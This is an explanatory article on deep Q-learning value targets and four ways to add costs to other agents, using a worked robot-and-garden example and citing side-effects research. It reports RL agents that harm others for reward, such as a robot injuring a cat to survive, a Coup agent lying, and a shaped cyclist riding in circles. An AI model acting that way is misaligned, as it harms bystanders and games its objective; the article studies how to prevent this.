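# Adding costs to other agents to the value targets of deep Q-learning

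## How a deep Q-network computes its value target, and what the target leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent might steer a robot or play a video game, and the reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, according to a rule that a designer wrote. Q-learning, a classic method that Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and corrects that estimate after every move. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, to make these estimates. Training moves each estimate towards a computed number, the value target.

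In the standard algorithm, the value target counts only the reward of the agent in training (the learning agent). Other people, animals and machines affect the target only by altering that reward. Researchers have proposed several ways to include the costs that the learning agent imposes on these other agents. They have tested the proposals mostly in small games and in gridworlds (simulated floors of squares where an agent moves one square at a time), which are far simpler than a street or an office.

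### States, rewards and Q-values

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a house behind a neighbour's garden. It can cross the garden, which takes 2 steps, or go round by the road, which takes 4. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and a further 10 for reaching the house. Crossing the garden also tramples the flower beds, which imposes a cost of 5 on the neighbour at the moment the robot steps in.

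The robot's position is its state, s. In each state it picks an action, a, and the environment returns the next state, s′, and the robot's own reward, r. Each such move is called a transition. An ordinary step has r = −1, and the step that reaches the house has r = −1 + 10 = 9. The neighbour's 5 is the cost to others, c, which is not included in r.

Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward two steps away keeps 81% of its value. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking that action and then following a given policy:

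Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The optimal Q-values are the Q-values of the best possible policy. An agent that has them can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. For the robot at its starting point, they are easy to work out by hand.

Crossing: −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1

Going round: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9 = 3.851

So the robot takes the shortcut. Discounting gives the shortcut a larger advantage than the step costs alone would. Without discounting, the shortcut would be worth 8 and the longer route 6, a gap of 2. With γ = 0.9, the gap is 3.249, because the longer route also delays the reward of 10.

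### The Q-learning update

A robot that has never made the trip does not have these numbers and must estimate them. Q-learning relies on an identity, the Bellman equation: the optimal value of an action equals the reward it brings plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. After each transition the algorithm moves its estimate part of the way towards the right-hand side of that identity:

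Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ y − Q(s, a) ], where y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here α is the step size and y is the value target. The reward r in y comes from the environment, and the rest comes from the algorithm's current estimate of the next state's value. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

With α = 0.5 and every estimate starting at zero, the target for the first step on the first trip through the garden is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. The estimate for crossing therefore drops to −0.5, which is far too low. The second step reaches the house and has a target of 9, so its estimate rises to 4.5. On the second trip, the first step's target uses this new estimate and becomes −1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 3.05, which raises the estimate for crossing to 1.275. On the third trip the target is 5.075 and the estimate rises to 3.175. The effect of the 10 at the house moves back along the route one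 step per trip, and after enough trips the estimate for crossing settles at 7.1.

Because the formula takes a maximum, the target assumes that the robot will act as well as possible from the next state on, whatever it actually does there. The robot can therefore take occasional random actions to discover new routes and still learn the values of the best policy. When Q-learning stores its values in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, they converge to the optimal values under standard conditions.

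### From a table to a network

A table doesn't work for a video game, because almost every screen is new. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced it with a neural network that takes the last four frames of an Atari game as input and outputs one Q-value for each possible action (4 to 18, depending on the game). For each transition, the algorithm computes the target y and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error, (y − Q(s, a))². The adjustment treats y as a constant, even though y also depends on a network's output, so it only moves the prediction towards the target.

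Consecutive frames of a game are very similar, and a network that trains on them in order can overfit to the most recent ones. Mnih and colleagues therefore kept a replay memory of the most recent million frames and trained on random batches of 32 stored transitions. Random sampling breaks up the correlations, and each stored transition can be used in many updates. The memory stores the state, action, reward and next state for each transition. It does not store the neighbour's cost, c, so a designer who wants to use c later must either add it to the memory or be able to recompute it from the stored values.

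The 2013 pseudocode computed the target with the very network it was training. In 2015 the same group, with more co-authors, added a target network: a copy of the Q-network, here written Q̂, which supplies the bootstrapped part of the target and stays fixed until the algorithm refreshes it from the original at set intervals. The standard target of deep Q-learning is then

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

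A deep Q-network computes the target with a separate copy of the network because one set of weights serves all states. If the same network provided both the prediction and the target, each update would change both, which can make the estimates diverge (*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

In the Atari system, when s′ ends the episode, there is no next action to value, so the target is y = r, which is 9 for the robot's last step. The target therefore leaves out any cost that arises after the episode ends. If the neighbour's plants die a week after the delivery, the target would not include that loss, even if the reward function penalized dead plants.

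The other feature is reward clipping. Because scores vary widely between Atari games, Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1 during training. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Clipping can therefore erase a penalty. Subtracting the neighbour's 5 from the reward for the first step through the garden gives −6, which clipping turns into −1, the reward for any ordinary step.

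### Later changes to the target

Double DQN changes how the algorithm values the next state. The standard target uses the target network both to pick the best next action and to say what that action is worth, and a maximum over noisy estimates tends to land on one that is too high. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, split the two jobs. The network in training picks the action and the target network values it:

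y = r + γ Q̂(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

Suppose the network in training assigns values of 6 and 4 to two next actions, and the target network assigns them 4.5 and 5.2. The standard target uses 5.2, the target network's maximum. Double DQN chooses the first action, which the network in training values more highly, and uses the target network's value for it, 4.5. This only partly separates choosing an action from valuing it, because the target network is an old copy of the network in training and shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, instead trained two Q-functions, each of which supplies values for the other's target, and scored higher than Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

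Multi-step targets bootstrap later. A two-step target adds up two observed rewards before it turns to an estimate: y = r₁ + γr₂ + γ² maxₐ′ Q̂(s″, a′), where s″ is the state two steps on. In the garden this is a large gain, since the target for crossing is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 on the very first trip, with no need for the news to travel back. Many current systems blend targets of different lengths through a recursion that runs backwards from the end of a stretch of experience:

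Rₜ = rₜ + γ [ κRₜ₊₁ + (1 − κ) maxₐ′ Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) ]

The mixing factor κ is written as λ in the literature, but λ is used below for the weight on costs to others. With κ = 0 the mixed target is the one-step target, and with κ = 1 it is the full sum of rewards to the end of the episode. A drawback of longer targets is that the observed rewards include the results of any random moves the agent made while exploring. A designer who adds costs to a multi-step target has to add them for every step it spans, or the target will include several steps of reward but only one step of harm.

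Distributional Q-learning, a further variant, predicts the whole probability distribution of the discounted sum of rewards instead of its mean.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents the 2015 form of the target to newcomers. In practice, some systems copy the network every few thousand steps, while others, as *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) describes, move the target network slightly towards the trained one at every step. Keeping a target network doubles the memory that the Q-networks occupy, which limits how large they can be. Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* that removing it lowered the area under the learning curve by 10% on 15 Atari games. They recovered the loss by keeping an old copy of only the last layer and training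 several output layers side by side, each on a target computed from the one before. Training nine such layers gave a result 6% better than using a full target network.

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, dropped both the target network and the large replay memory. Their algorithm, PQN, collects fresh transitions from many copies of the environment at once and uses LayerNorm to normalise the signals inside the network. They proved that LayerNorm, together with a mild penalty on large weights, makes the updates converge if the network is wide enough. On ten Atari games, a multi-step target with a mixing factor of 0.65 clearly outperformed the one-step target.

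LayerNorm does not seem to be the whole explanation, though. The networks that Vincent and colleagues tested also had it, and they still lost 10% without a target network. Those experiments used one-step targets and a replay memory of older experience, and PQN uses neither. Deep Q-learning now has several versions, so a cost term that works well in one may need retesting in another.

### What the target leaves out

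All these variants rework the second half of the target, the part that estimates the future. They leave r as the designer wrote it. The garden shows what follows from that. Once the estimates have settled, the targets for the six possible transitions are these:

| Transition | Own reward r | Cost to neighbour c | Value target y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to garden | −1 | 5 | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 |
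| Garden to house | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Start to first corner | −1 | 0 | −1 + 0.9 × 5.39 = 3.851 |
| First to second corner | −1 | 0 | −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39 |
| Second to third corner | −1 | 0 | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 |
| Third corner to house | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The targets in the last column don't depend on the third column. They would be the same if the neighbour lost 500 instead of 5, or gained 5. The robot gains 3.249 by crossing and the neighbour loses 5, but the calculation leaves out the neighbour's loss.

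The size of the robot's gain hardly matters either, because the robot takes the action with the highest value, even if the difference is small. Suppose the road were as short as the garden path, but a slope lowered the robot's reward by 0.01 on the first step. Crossing the garden would still have a value of 7.1 and taking the road 7.09, so the robot would trample the flowers. More training, a larger network or a better estimator would not help, because they would only bring the robot's estimates closer to 7.1 and 7.09.

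Harm to others can still affect the target indirectly, when it changes the learning agent's own future rewards. If a neighbour locks the gate after the first visit, the value of planning to cross again falls. But harming others can also increase the agent's rewards. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) built a gridworld where a robot shares a room with a wandering cat and either can injure the other. An injured cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot. The robot they trained with the standard target injured the cat more often than the robots they trained to give weight to the cat, and it survived more easily as a result.

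The general form of this problem has been a standard topic in AI safety since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed avoiding negative side effects among five practical research problems. In its example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in the way. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". They attributed the problem to the objective, not the learning, so it would persist even with unlimited data.

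The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the vase breaks, which works for any harm the designer thinks of in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every harm, since the same robot might also short out a socket or gouge a wall. They saw two reasons to look for a more general solution. First, side effects are probably bad on average, because people's surroundings tend to reflect what they want, and a careless change is more likely to make them worse than better. Second, the same side effects occur in very different jobs. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might also work for the other.

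Much of the work that followed tries to penalise change to the environment as such. In the same paper, however, Amodei and colleagues remark that side effects are a proxy for what people really care about, which is negative externalities: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." In economics, a negative externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose action causes it.

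A penalty on change, used as a proxy for harm, can penalise harmless actions and miss harmful ones. If the neighbour had been meaning to clear the flower beds anyway, the robot's tracks would be a large change but do no harm. If the robot waits for an hour in front of the neighbour's gate and then drives off, it leaves the scene unchanged, but the neighbour has lost an hour. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the remark about externalities and adds that the same effect may be good for one agent and bad for another, which no single measure of change can capture.

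Counting externalities therefore takes more information than counting changes, because someone has to know or estimate how good an outcome is for the neighbour, whose rewards the robot does not receive and may never observe. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were still a long way from having models of other agents rich enough to estimate this.

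## Where the cost term can enter the target

Even if someone can supply a number for the harm to the neighbour, the robot's designer still has to decide where to include it. Researchers have used four main designs: subtracting the cost from the reward at each step, adding the neighbour's value once when the episode ends, adding that value at every step, or training a second network on the costs and subtracting its prediction when the robot picks an action.

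In the garden example, where the cost term enters the target can change the robot's behaviour, even with the same harm and the same weight on that harm. The robot may go round by the road, cross the flower beds or stay at the start forever. The garden figures below are worked out by hand.

### Subtracting the cost from the reward

The simplest design leaves the algorithm alone and changes the reward:

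y = r − λc + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

The penalty weight λ is the number of units of the robot's own reward that offset one unit of cost. With λ = 1, the target for the step into the garden is −1 − 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 2.1, down from 7.1. The road is still worth 3.851, so the robot takes the road. Any λ above (7.1 − 3.851) / 5, or about 0.65, has the same effect.

Because this is ordinary Q-learning on a different reward function, a table of values still converges under the standard conditions.

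Bussmann and colleagues included this design as a comparison in their experiment in the room with the cat. The robot received a reward of 1 for each step it survived, for up to 500 steps, and −100 for injuring the cat. On average over five training runs, the penalty reduced injuries compared with the standard target.

For agents that act at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add the other agents' rewards at each step. This has the same form, with gains counting as negative costs.

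The garden is an easy case because the whole cost of 5 occurs at once. Now suppose that the harm builds up slowly. The neighbour gets 2 units of enjoyment per step from an intact garden and 1.5 from a trampled one. With γ = 0.9, an endless stream of 2 is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 and a stream of 1.5 is worth 15, so the total loss is still 5. But if the robot is penalized 0.5 for each step of reduced enjoyment, the penalties stop when the episode ends, after two steps. Their discounted sum is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so crossing is worth 6.15 and the robot tramples the flowers. The other 4.05 of the neighbour's loss comes after the parcel has arrived, so the robot's target leaves it out.

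The designer can deal with this either by forecasting the whole loss and charging 5 immediately, as in the original example, or by adding a term to the target that represents the neighbour's future after the delivery.

### Adding the other agent's value when the episode ends

Let V(s) be the other agent's value: the expected discounted sum of the rewards it will receive from state s on, if the learning agent does no further harm. For the neighbour, V is 20 while the garden is intact and 15 once the robot has trampled it. The end-of-episode design uses V in the last target only:

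y = r + γλV(s′) if s′ ends the episode

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) otherwise

The factor γ appears because the neighbour's later rewards start one step after the robot's last one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use this form for a setting in which the learning agent acts alone and the others act after it has finished. Q-learning then propagates the final value back to earlier moves, so an early move has a lower value if it leads to a final state that is worse for someone else.

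With λ = 1, the target for the last step through the garden is 9 + 0.9 × 15 = 22.5, and the target for the first step is −1 + 0.9 × 22.5 = 19.25. The longer route is worth 3.851 + 0.6561 × 20 = 16.973. So the robot crosses the garden, although its target now includes the neighbour's value and λ is the same as before.

Discounting causes this. The neighbour's 20 arrives after four steps and shrinks to 13.122, while the 15 arrives after two steps and shrinks only to 12.15. The difference of less than 1 is too small to outweigh the robot's gain of 3.249. The neighbour was also enjoying the garden during those four steps, but this design leaves out everything that happens to her before the delivery, so finishing early appears to benefit her.

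One repair is to count both the neighbour's rewards during the episode and her value at the end. The totals are then 7.1 + 15 = 22.1 for crossing and 3.851 + 20 = 23.851 for going round. Going round is ahead by 1.751, the same gap that the penalty of 5 produced.

The other repair is to set V to zero for an intact garden, so that a trampled one has a value of −5. Crossing is then worth 7.1 − 0.81 × 5 = 3.05, and the robot takes the road. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that if the final value is negative, the agent can put off the penalty by not finishing. Suppose the damage were 25 and the robot were already standing in the flower bed. Delivering the parcel would be worth 9 − 0.9 × 25 = −13.5. Standing still forever, at −1 per step, would be worth −10, so the robot would stay where it was.

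A design that uses only the final state also misses any harm that ends before then, such as the hour the neighbour loses when the robot blocks her gate.

### Adding the other agent's value at every step

It seems natural to fix these omissions by adding V throughout the episode:

y = r + λV(s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

This counts the same rewards many times. Take another agent that receives 1 per step forever, whatever the learning agent does. With γ = 0.99, its value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The target adds 100 at this step, and the bootstrapped part already includes the 100 from the next step, the 100 from the step after that and so on, each discounted once more. With λ = 1 the sum is

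100 + 99 + 98.01 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.99) = 10,000

The other agent will only ever receive rewards worth 100. The error arises because V is already a sum over the future, and the Bellman equation sums it over the future again. The first reward after the learning agent's move appears in one copy of V, the second reward in two copies, the third in three. A smaller λ would bring the total down, but it would leave this tilt towards the distant future in place. (Some versions put a further γ before V, which makes the total 9,900.)

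In the garden example, double counting stops the robot from making the delivery. Each step the robot spends outside an undamaged garden adds another 20. Waiting at the start forever adds 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200 on the neighbour's behalf and subtracts 10 for the waiting, for a total of 190, while going round the garden is worth only 72.631.

Multiplying V by (1 − γ) restores the right total. In the steady example each step now adds 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the discounted sum is 100 again. If the episode can end, the last step needs the full V, because no later steps will supply the rest:

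y = r + (1 − γ)λV(s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) before the end

y = r + λV(s′) at the end

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses these weights for a bonus that rewards an agent for keeping future tasks achievable. The paper interprets γ as the probability that the current task continues. Under this interpretation, each state has a probability of 1 − γ of being the task's last, and the target counts what the agent would leave behind if it stopped there.

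The weights along any route add up to 1. For the two steps through the garden they are 0.1 and 0.9, and for the four steps by road they are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729. The neighbour's contribution is therefore a weighted average of V over the states on the route and no longer depends on the route's length. Crossing the garden is worth 7.1 + 15 = 22.1, and going round by road is worth 3.851 + 20 = 23.851. These totals are the same as when the designer counts the neighbour's rewards during the episode and her value at the end.

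The factor works for lasting harm but gives brief harm too little weight. If the robot's move makes the other agent lose a single reward of 1 and everything then returns to normal, only one copy of V includes the loss. With γ = 0.99, the loss enters the target with a weight of 0.01 when it should have a weight of about 1. A penalty on the reward works better for brief harm.

Empathic DQN, the method of Bussmann and colleagues, also puts a value for the other agent into every target, but it avoids double counting in a different way. It trains a selfish network to learn the robot's own value by the standard rule, and a second network to learn a weighted average of that value and an estimate of the cat's. The targets for both networks take their future values from the selfish network, so the cat's value in one of the second network's targets is never carried back into an earlier one. The drawback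 is that the robot's share of each of the second network's targets assumes that the robot will act selfishly from the next state on, which it will not do.

### A cost term that cancels out

Another way to avoid counting V repeatedly is to add only the change in it. Each move then raises or lowers the robot's reward by as much as it raises or lowers the neighbour's value. Since V(s′) lies one step in the future, a designer might discount it and add γV(s′) − V(s) to each reward.

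This formula has long been used in reinforcement learning, where it is meant to leave the final behaviour unchanged. Designers often add small bonuses to help an agent learn faster, a practice known as reward shaping, but badly chosen bonuses can distort what it learns. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

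Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proposed the remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. A cyclist that rides in a circle then loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged, and that any other form of bonus changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

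A designer who uses the other agent's value as the potential therefore gets a cost term with a guarantee that it will not change the agent's behaviour. The proof takes a few lines. Start from the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-values and subtract V(s) from both sides. On the right, add γV(s′) and take it away again inside the maximum, where it makes no difference to which action is best:

Q(s, a) − V(s) = expected value of r + [γV(s′) − V(s)] + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)]

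This is the Bellman equation for the reward with the cost term added, and its solution is Q(s, a) − V(s). Subtracting the same V(s) from every action's value in a state leaves the order of the actions unchanged. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves the related result that a learner with this kind of bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential. The neighbour's welfare would affect the robot's initial Q-values, and training would gradually remove that effect.

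The treatment of the last state decides whether anything survives. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the bonuses over an episode of N steps. With V as the potential, the sum is

[γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γV(s_N) − V(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺV(s_N) − V(s₀)

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values remain in the sum. The starting value V(s₀) is the same whatever the robot does, so only the final value, γᴺV(s_N), can depend on its actions.

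If the designer sets the final value to zero, the term doesn't change which route is better. The penalty is 6.5 for stepping into the garden (0.9 × 15 − 20 = −6.5) and only 2 for the first step along the road. At the house, where the value drops to zero, the penalty is 15 after crossing the garden but 20 after taking the road, because the trampled garden has less value left to lose. After discounting, the penalties on each route total exactly 20, so crossing keeps its lead of 3.249. The same is true of a task that never ends, because γᴺ shrinks to zero.

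If the designer keeps the true final value, the term equals the one in the end-of-episode design minus a constant. The robot then has an incentive to spare the neighbour, but it also has the incentive to hurry that made it cross the garden in the example above.

Setting the final state's potential to zero is good practice in reward shaping, so this is an easy mistake to make. Grześ recommends it and gives an example with two end states whose rewards are 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, respectively, the shaping bonus makes the worse ending look better whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Code that follows Grześ's advice would remove this effect, which is a bug when the goal is to speed up learning but is intended when the agent should give up reward for another's sake. He applies the rule to every state where an episode stops, including when a time limit cuts the episode short.

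A small change to the formula avoids the trap. Leave out the γ and add V(s′) − V(s), keeping the true value of V in the final state. This can be split into two parts:

V(s′) − V(s) = [γV(s′) − V(s)] + (1 − γ)V(s′)

The part in brackets telescopes as before. The rest is the corrected every-step term, so the plain difference is equivalent to the (1 − γ) design minus a constant and gives the same choices. In the garden, it subtracts 5 from the robot's reward for stepping in and nothing afterwards, which is the original penalty. But like the (1 − γ) design, it barely penalizes brief harms, because the robot regains the lost reward when the other agent recovers. To count these harms, a designer can penalize falls in V without rewarding rises.

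These are the values of the robot's options at the start, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9:

| Term added to the robot's reward | Crossing | Going round | Waiting forever | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 3.851 | −10 | Cross |
| −c | 2.1 | 3.851 | −10 | Go round |
| γV(s′), last step only | 19.25 | 16.973 | −10 | Cross |
| V(s′), every step | 35.6 | 72.631 | 190 | Wait |
| (1 − γ)V(s′), then V(s′) on the last step | 22.1 | 23.851 | 10 | Go round |
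| γV(s′) − V(s), final value set to 0 | −12.9 | −16.149 | −30 | Cross |
| γV(s′) − V(s), final value kept | −0.75 | −3.027 | −30 | Cross |
| V(s′) − V(s), final value kept | 2.1 | 3.851 | −10 | Go round |

### A separate critic for the costs

All the designs so far mix the robot's interests and the neighbour's into a single number. Once training is over, nobody can tell from a Q-value of 2.1 whether the action is harmless and barely useful or very useful and harmful. A cost critic keeps the two apart. It is a second network, C(s, a), that predicts the discounted sum of future costs to others, and the agent subtracts its prediction when it chooses:

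action = argmaxₐ [ Q(s, a) − λC(s, a) ]

For the robot at the start, crossing has Q = 7.1 and C = 5, and going round has Q = 3.851 and C = 0. With λ = 1, Q − λC is 2.1 for crossing and 3.851 for going round, the same values as with the penalised reward.

Each network needs its own value target, and there is a wrong way to build them that looks entirely natural. The reward network could bootstrap on the action with the highest reward, and the cost critic on the action with the lowest cost. Suppose that the next state offers two actions. One brings a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, and the other brings a reward of 2 and no cost. The reward network reports the best reward, 10, and the cost critic reports the lowest cost, 0. Together they promise 10 − 0 = 10. No action delivers that. The first is worth 0 and the second is worth 2, so an agent could turn down a certain 5 elsewhere to reach a state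 where it can get only 2. (Running unmodified Q-learning code on the costs, with its maximum left in, makes the opposite mistake, and the critic predicts the greatest harm that the agent could do.)

In the garden example, this inconsistency can leave the robot stuck if it is allowed to wait at the start for the usual reward of −1. The reward network's estimate for waiting is −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39, calculated as if the robot will cross the garden next. The cost critic's estimate for waiting is 0, calculated as if it won't. The combined value of 5.39 is higher than the 3.851 for going round and the 2.1 for crossing, so the robot waits. It keeps waiting because the calculation is the same at every step.

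Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state like this an attractor. In their example, an agent can reach one of two goals, worth r₁ and r₂, and reaching either ends the episode. Standing still appears to be worth γr₁ + γr₂, because each estimator expects the agent to reach its own goal next. If each goal is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, standing still appears to be worth 1.8, while moving to either goal is worth 1. They compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies between food and water because it cannot choose, but note that the agent's problem does not come from a tie and that adding random moves does not fix it.

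Russell and Zimdars had described the problem in 2003 in their work on Q-decomposition, a design in which an agent consists of several subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent reports a Q-value for every action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent behaves suboptimally if each subagent runs Q-learning, because each then values the future as if it alone will choose all later actions. They instead had the subagents learn by Sarsa, which bootstraps on the action the agent actually takes next. The subagents then all evaluate the same policy, and choosing actions by the sum of their Q-values leads to the globally optimal policy.

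Sarsa has a drawback of its own. The action that the agent actually takes is sometimes a random one, so the values describe an agent that is still exploring. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, kept the shared action but chose it differently: every component bootstraps on the action that is best for the sum. For a reward network and a cost critic, the targets are

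a* = argmaxₐ′ [ Q̂(s′, a′) − λĈ(s′, a′) ]

y = r + γQ̂(s′, a*)

y_c = c + γĈ(s′, a*)

where Ĉ is the target copy of the cost critic. In the example with two actions, a* is the second one, and the networks report a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. For the waiting robot, a* at the start is to go round, so waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3.851 = 2.466 and the robot sets off at once.

Subtracting λ times the cost target from the reward target gives

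y − λy_c = r − λc + γ maxₐ′ [ Q̂(s′, a′) − λĈ(s′, a′) ]

which is the penalised-reward target applied to the difference of the two networks. So a correctly trained cost critic should lead to the same behaviour as the penalised reward, provided that both networks use the same γ. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved, for values in a table, that the sum converges to the optimal Q-values and that each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. Laroche and colleagues are more cautious about estimators that each receive only part of the state, such as a cost critic whose input covers only the neighbour's garden. With a shared action, these have no general guarantee of convergence.

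Small-scale experiments agree with the theory. Juozapaitis and colleagues built Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the episode. Agents that bootstrapped on a shared action learned the optimal route. The agent with separate maxima walked to the square just below the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. Its gold component predicted that it could still collect gold after hitting the wall, and its treasure component predicted that it could still take the treasure. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft simulation, the agents with a shared action learned to land safely, while the one with separate maxima got steadily worse. Laroche and colleagues tested a simplified Ms. Pac-Man in an 11-by-11 maze. The separate maxima became very unstable as soon as the game included some noise, while the shared action reached similar scores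 and tolerated the noise.

The main reason to accept the extra network is that λ stays outside it, so a designer can inspect the predicted harm of each action and change the weight after training. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) did this with a deep Q-network that plays Coup, a card game in which players gain by claiming cards they do not hold. It split the reward into four components: winning, challenging other players, lying successfully and baiting opponents into false challenges. The agent multiplies each component's Q-value by a weight and adds the results, and all components bootstrap on the action with the highest weighted sum. Setting the weight on lying to zero or below made the agents more honest, and they could still win games. Lying in a card game is only loosely a cost to others, but the same method would apply to a cost critic.

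Changing the weight after training leaves the networks slightly out of date, because they learned the consequences of the old policy. Suppose the robot trained with λ = 0, so it always crossed the garden, and it now stands at a depot one step before the start. Its networks estimate that walking to the start has a reward of −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39 and a cost of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the designer raises λ to 1, the combined value is 0.89. But with the new weight the robot would go round by the road, so walking to the start is worth 2.466. If another job at the depot offered 2, the robot would wrongly take it. The convergence proof of Keane and colleagues is similarly limited, since it covers the weighted sum used in training but not components whose weight was zero. A large change to λ therefore calls for more training, though a small one may be harmless.

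The four designs need different information:

| Design | What the designer needs to know | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised reward | The cost of each transition during training, including a forecast of any harm that continues after the episode | Harm happens at a recognisable moment and λ will not change; also for brief harms |
| Value at the end of the episode | Which states end the episode, and the other agent's value in each of them | Other agents act after the learning agent has finished; combine it with per-step costs if they are also affected earlier |
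| Value at every step, multiplied by (1 − γ) | The other agent's value in every state, and which states end the episode | Harm is lasting and the episode may stop at any time |
| Cost critic | The cost of each transition during training, and a first choice of λ to select the shared action | The designer wants to inspect predicted harm separately or expects to adjust λ later |

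## Using the other agents' own rewards, given or inferred

All these designs need a number for the other agent's cost or value, and the most direct source is that agent's own reward function. Sometimes the designer has this function, for example when the other agent is a robot from the same factory. Otherwise, the learning agent can try to infer it from the other agent's behavior.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues work on the first case. They assume the designer can list the value functions that other agents might have and assign each a probability. They leave open how to obtain a realistic list, but suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing.

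### Turning a list of possible values into one number

In the end-of-episode design, the designer may not know who will use the place next or what they will want. Each value function V on the list can stand for a different person or for a different guess about the same person, and P(V) is its probability. The last target then uses F(s′), a single number that condenses the list, in place of V(s′). Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define F in three ways:

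Expected value: F(s′) = sum over all V of P(V) × V(s′)

Worst case: F(s′) = the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) above zero

No negative change: F(s′) = sum over all V of P(V) × min[ V(s′), V(s₀) ]

In the third formula, s₀ is the learning agent's starting state. F falls if the agent leaves someone worse off than in s₀, but leaving them better off does not raise F.

A small example shows how the three differ. A robot finds a doll on square 8 of a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 10, and it can leave the doll on any square. One of three children, all equally likely, will want it next. They enter at squares 0, 1 and 10, and each square they walk costs them 1. The example leaves out the robot's own walking.

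| Doll left on | Child at 0 | Child at 1 | Child at 10 | Expected value | Worst case | No negative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | −1 | 0 | −9 | −3.33 | −9 | −8 |
| Square 5 | −5 | −4 | −5 | −4.67 | −5 | −6.67 |
| Square 8 | −8 | −7 | −2 | −5.67 | −8 | −5.67 |

Maximising the expected value puts the doll on square 1, close to two of the children, although the third would have to walk 9 squares. Maximising the worst case puts it in the middle. The last formula leaves it where it was, because any move to the left harms the child at 10, and the gains of the other two don't count.

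Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern on a grid with six agents who all wanted to play with a doll. With λ = 10, the learning agent left the doll near most of the agents under the first formula and as close as possible to the furthest agent under the second. Under the third, it put the doll back where it had been, because moving it would have harmed one agent.

In the third formula, each V is a single number, so a harm and a benefit to the same person can cancel out. A robot that breaks a neighbour's fence and then mends her gate may leave her V unchanged. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy may do harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

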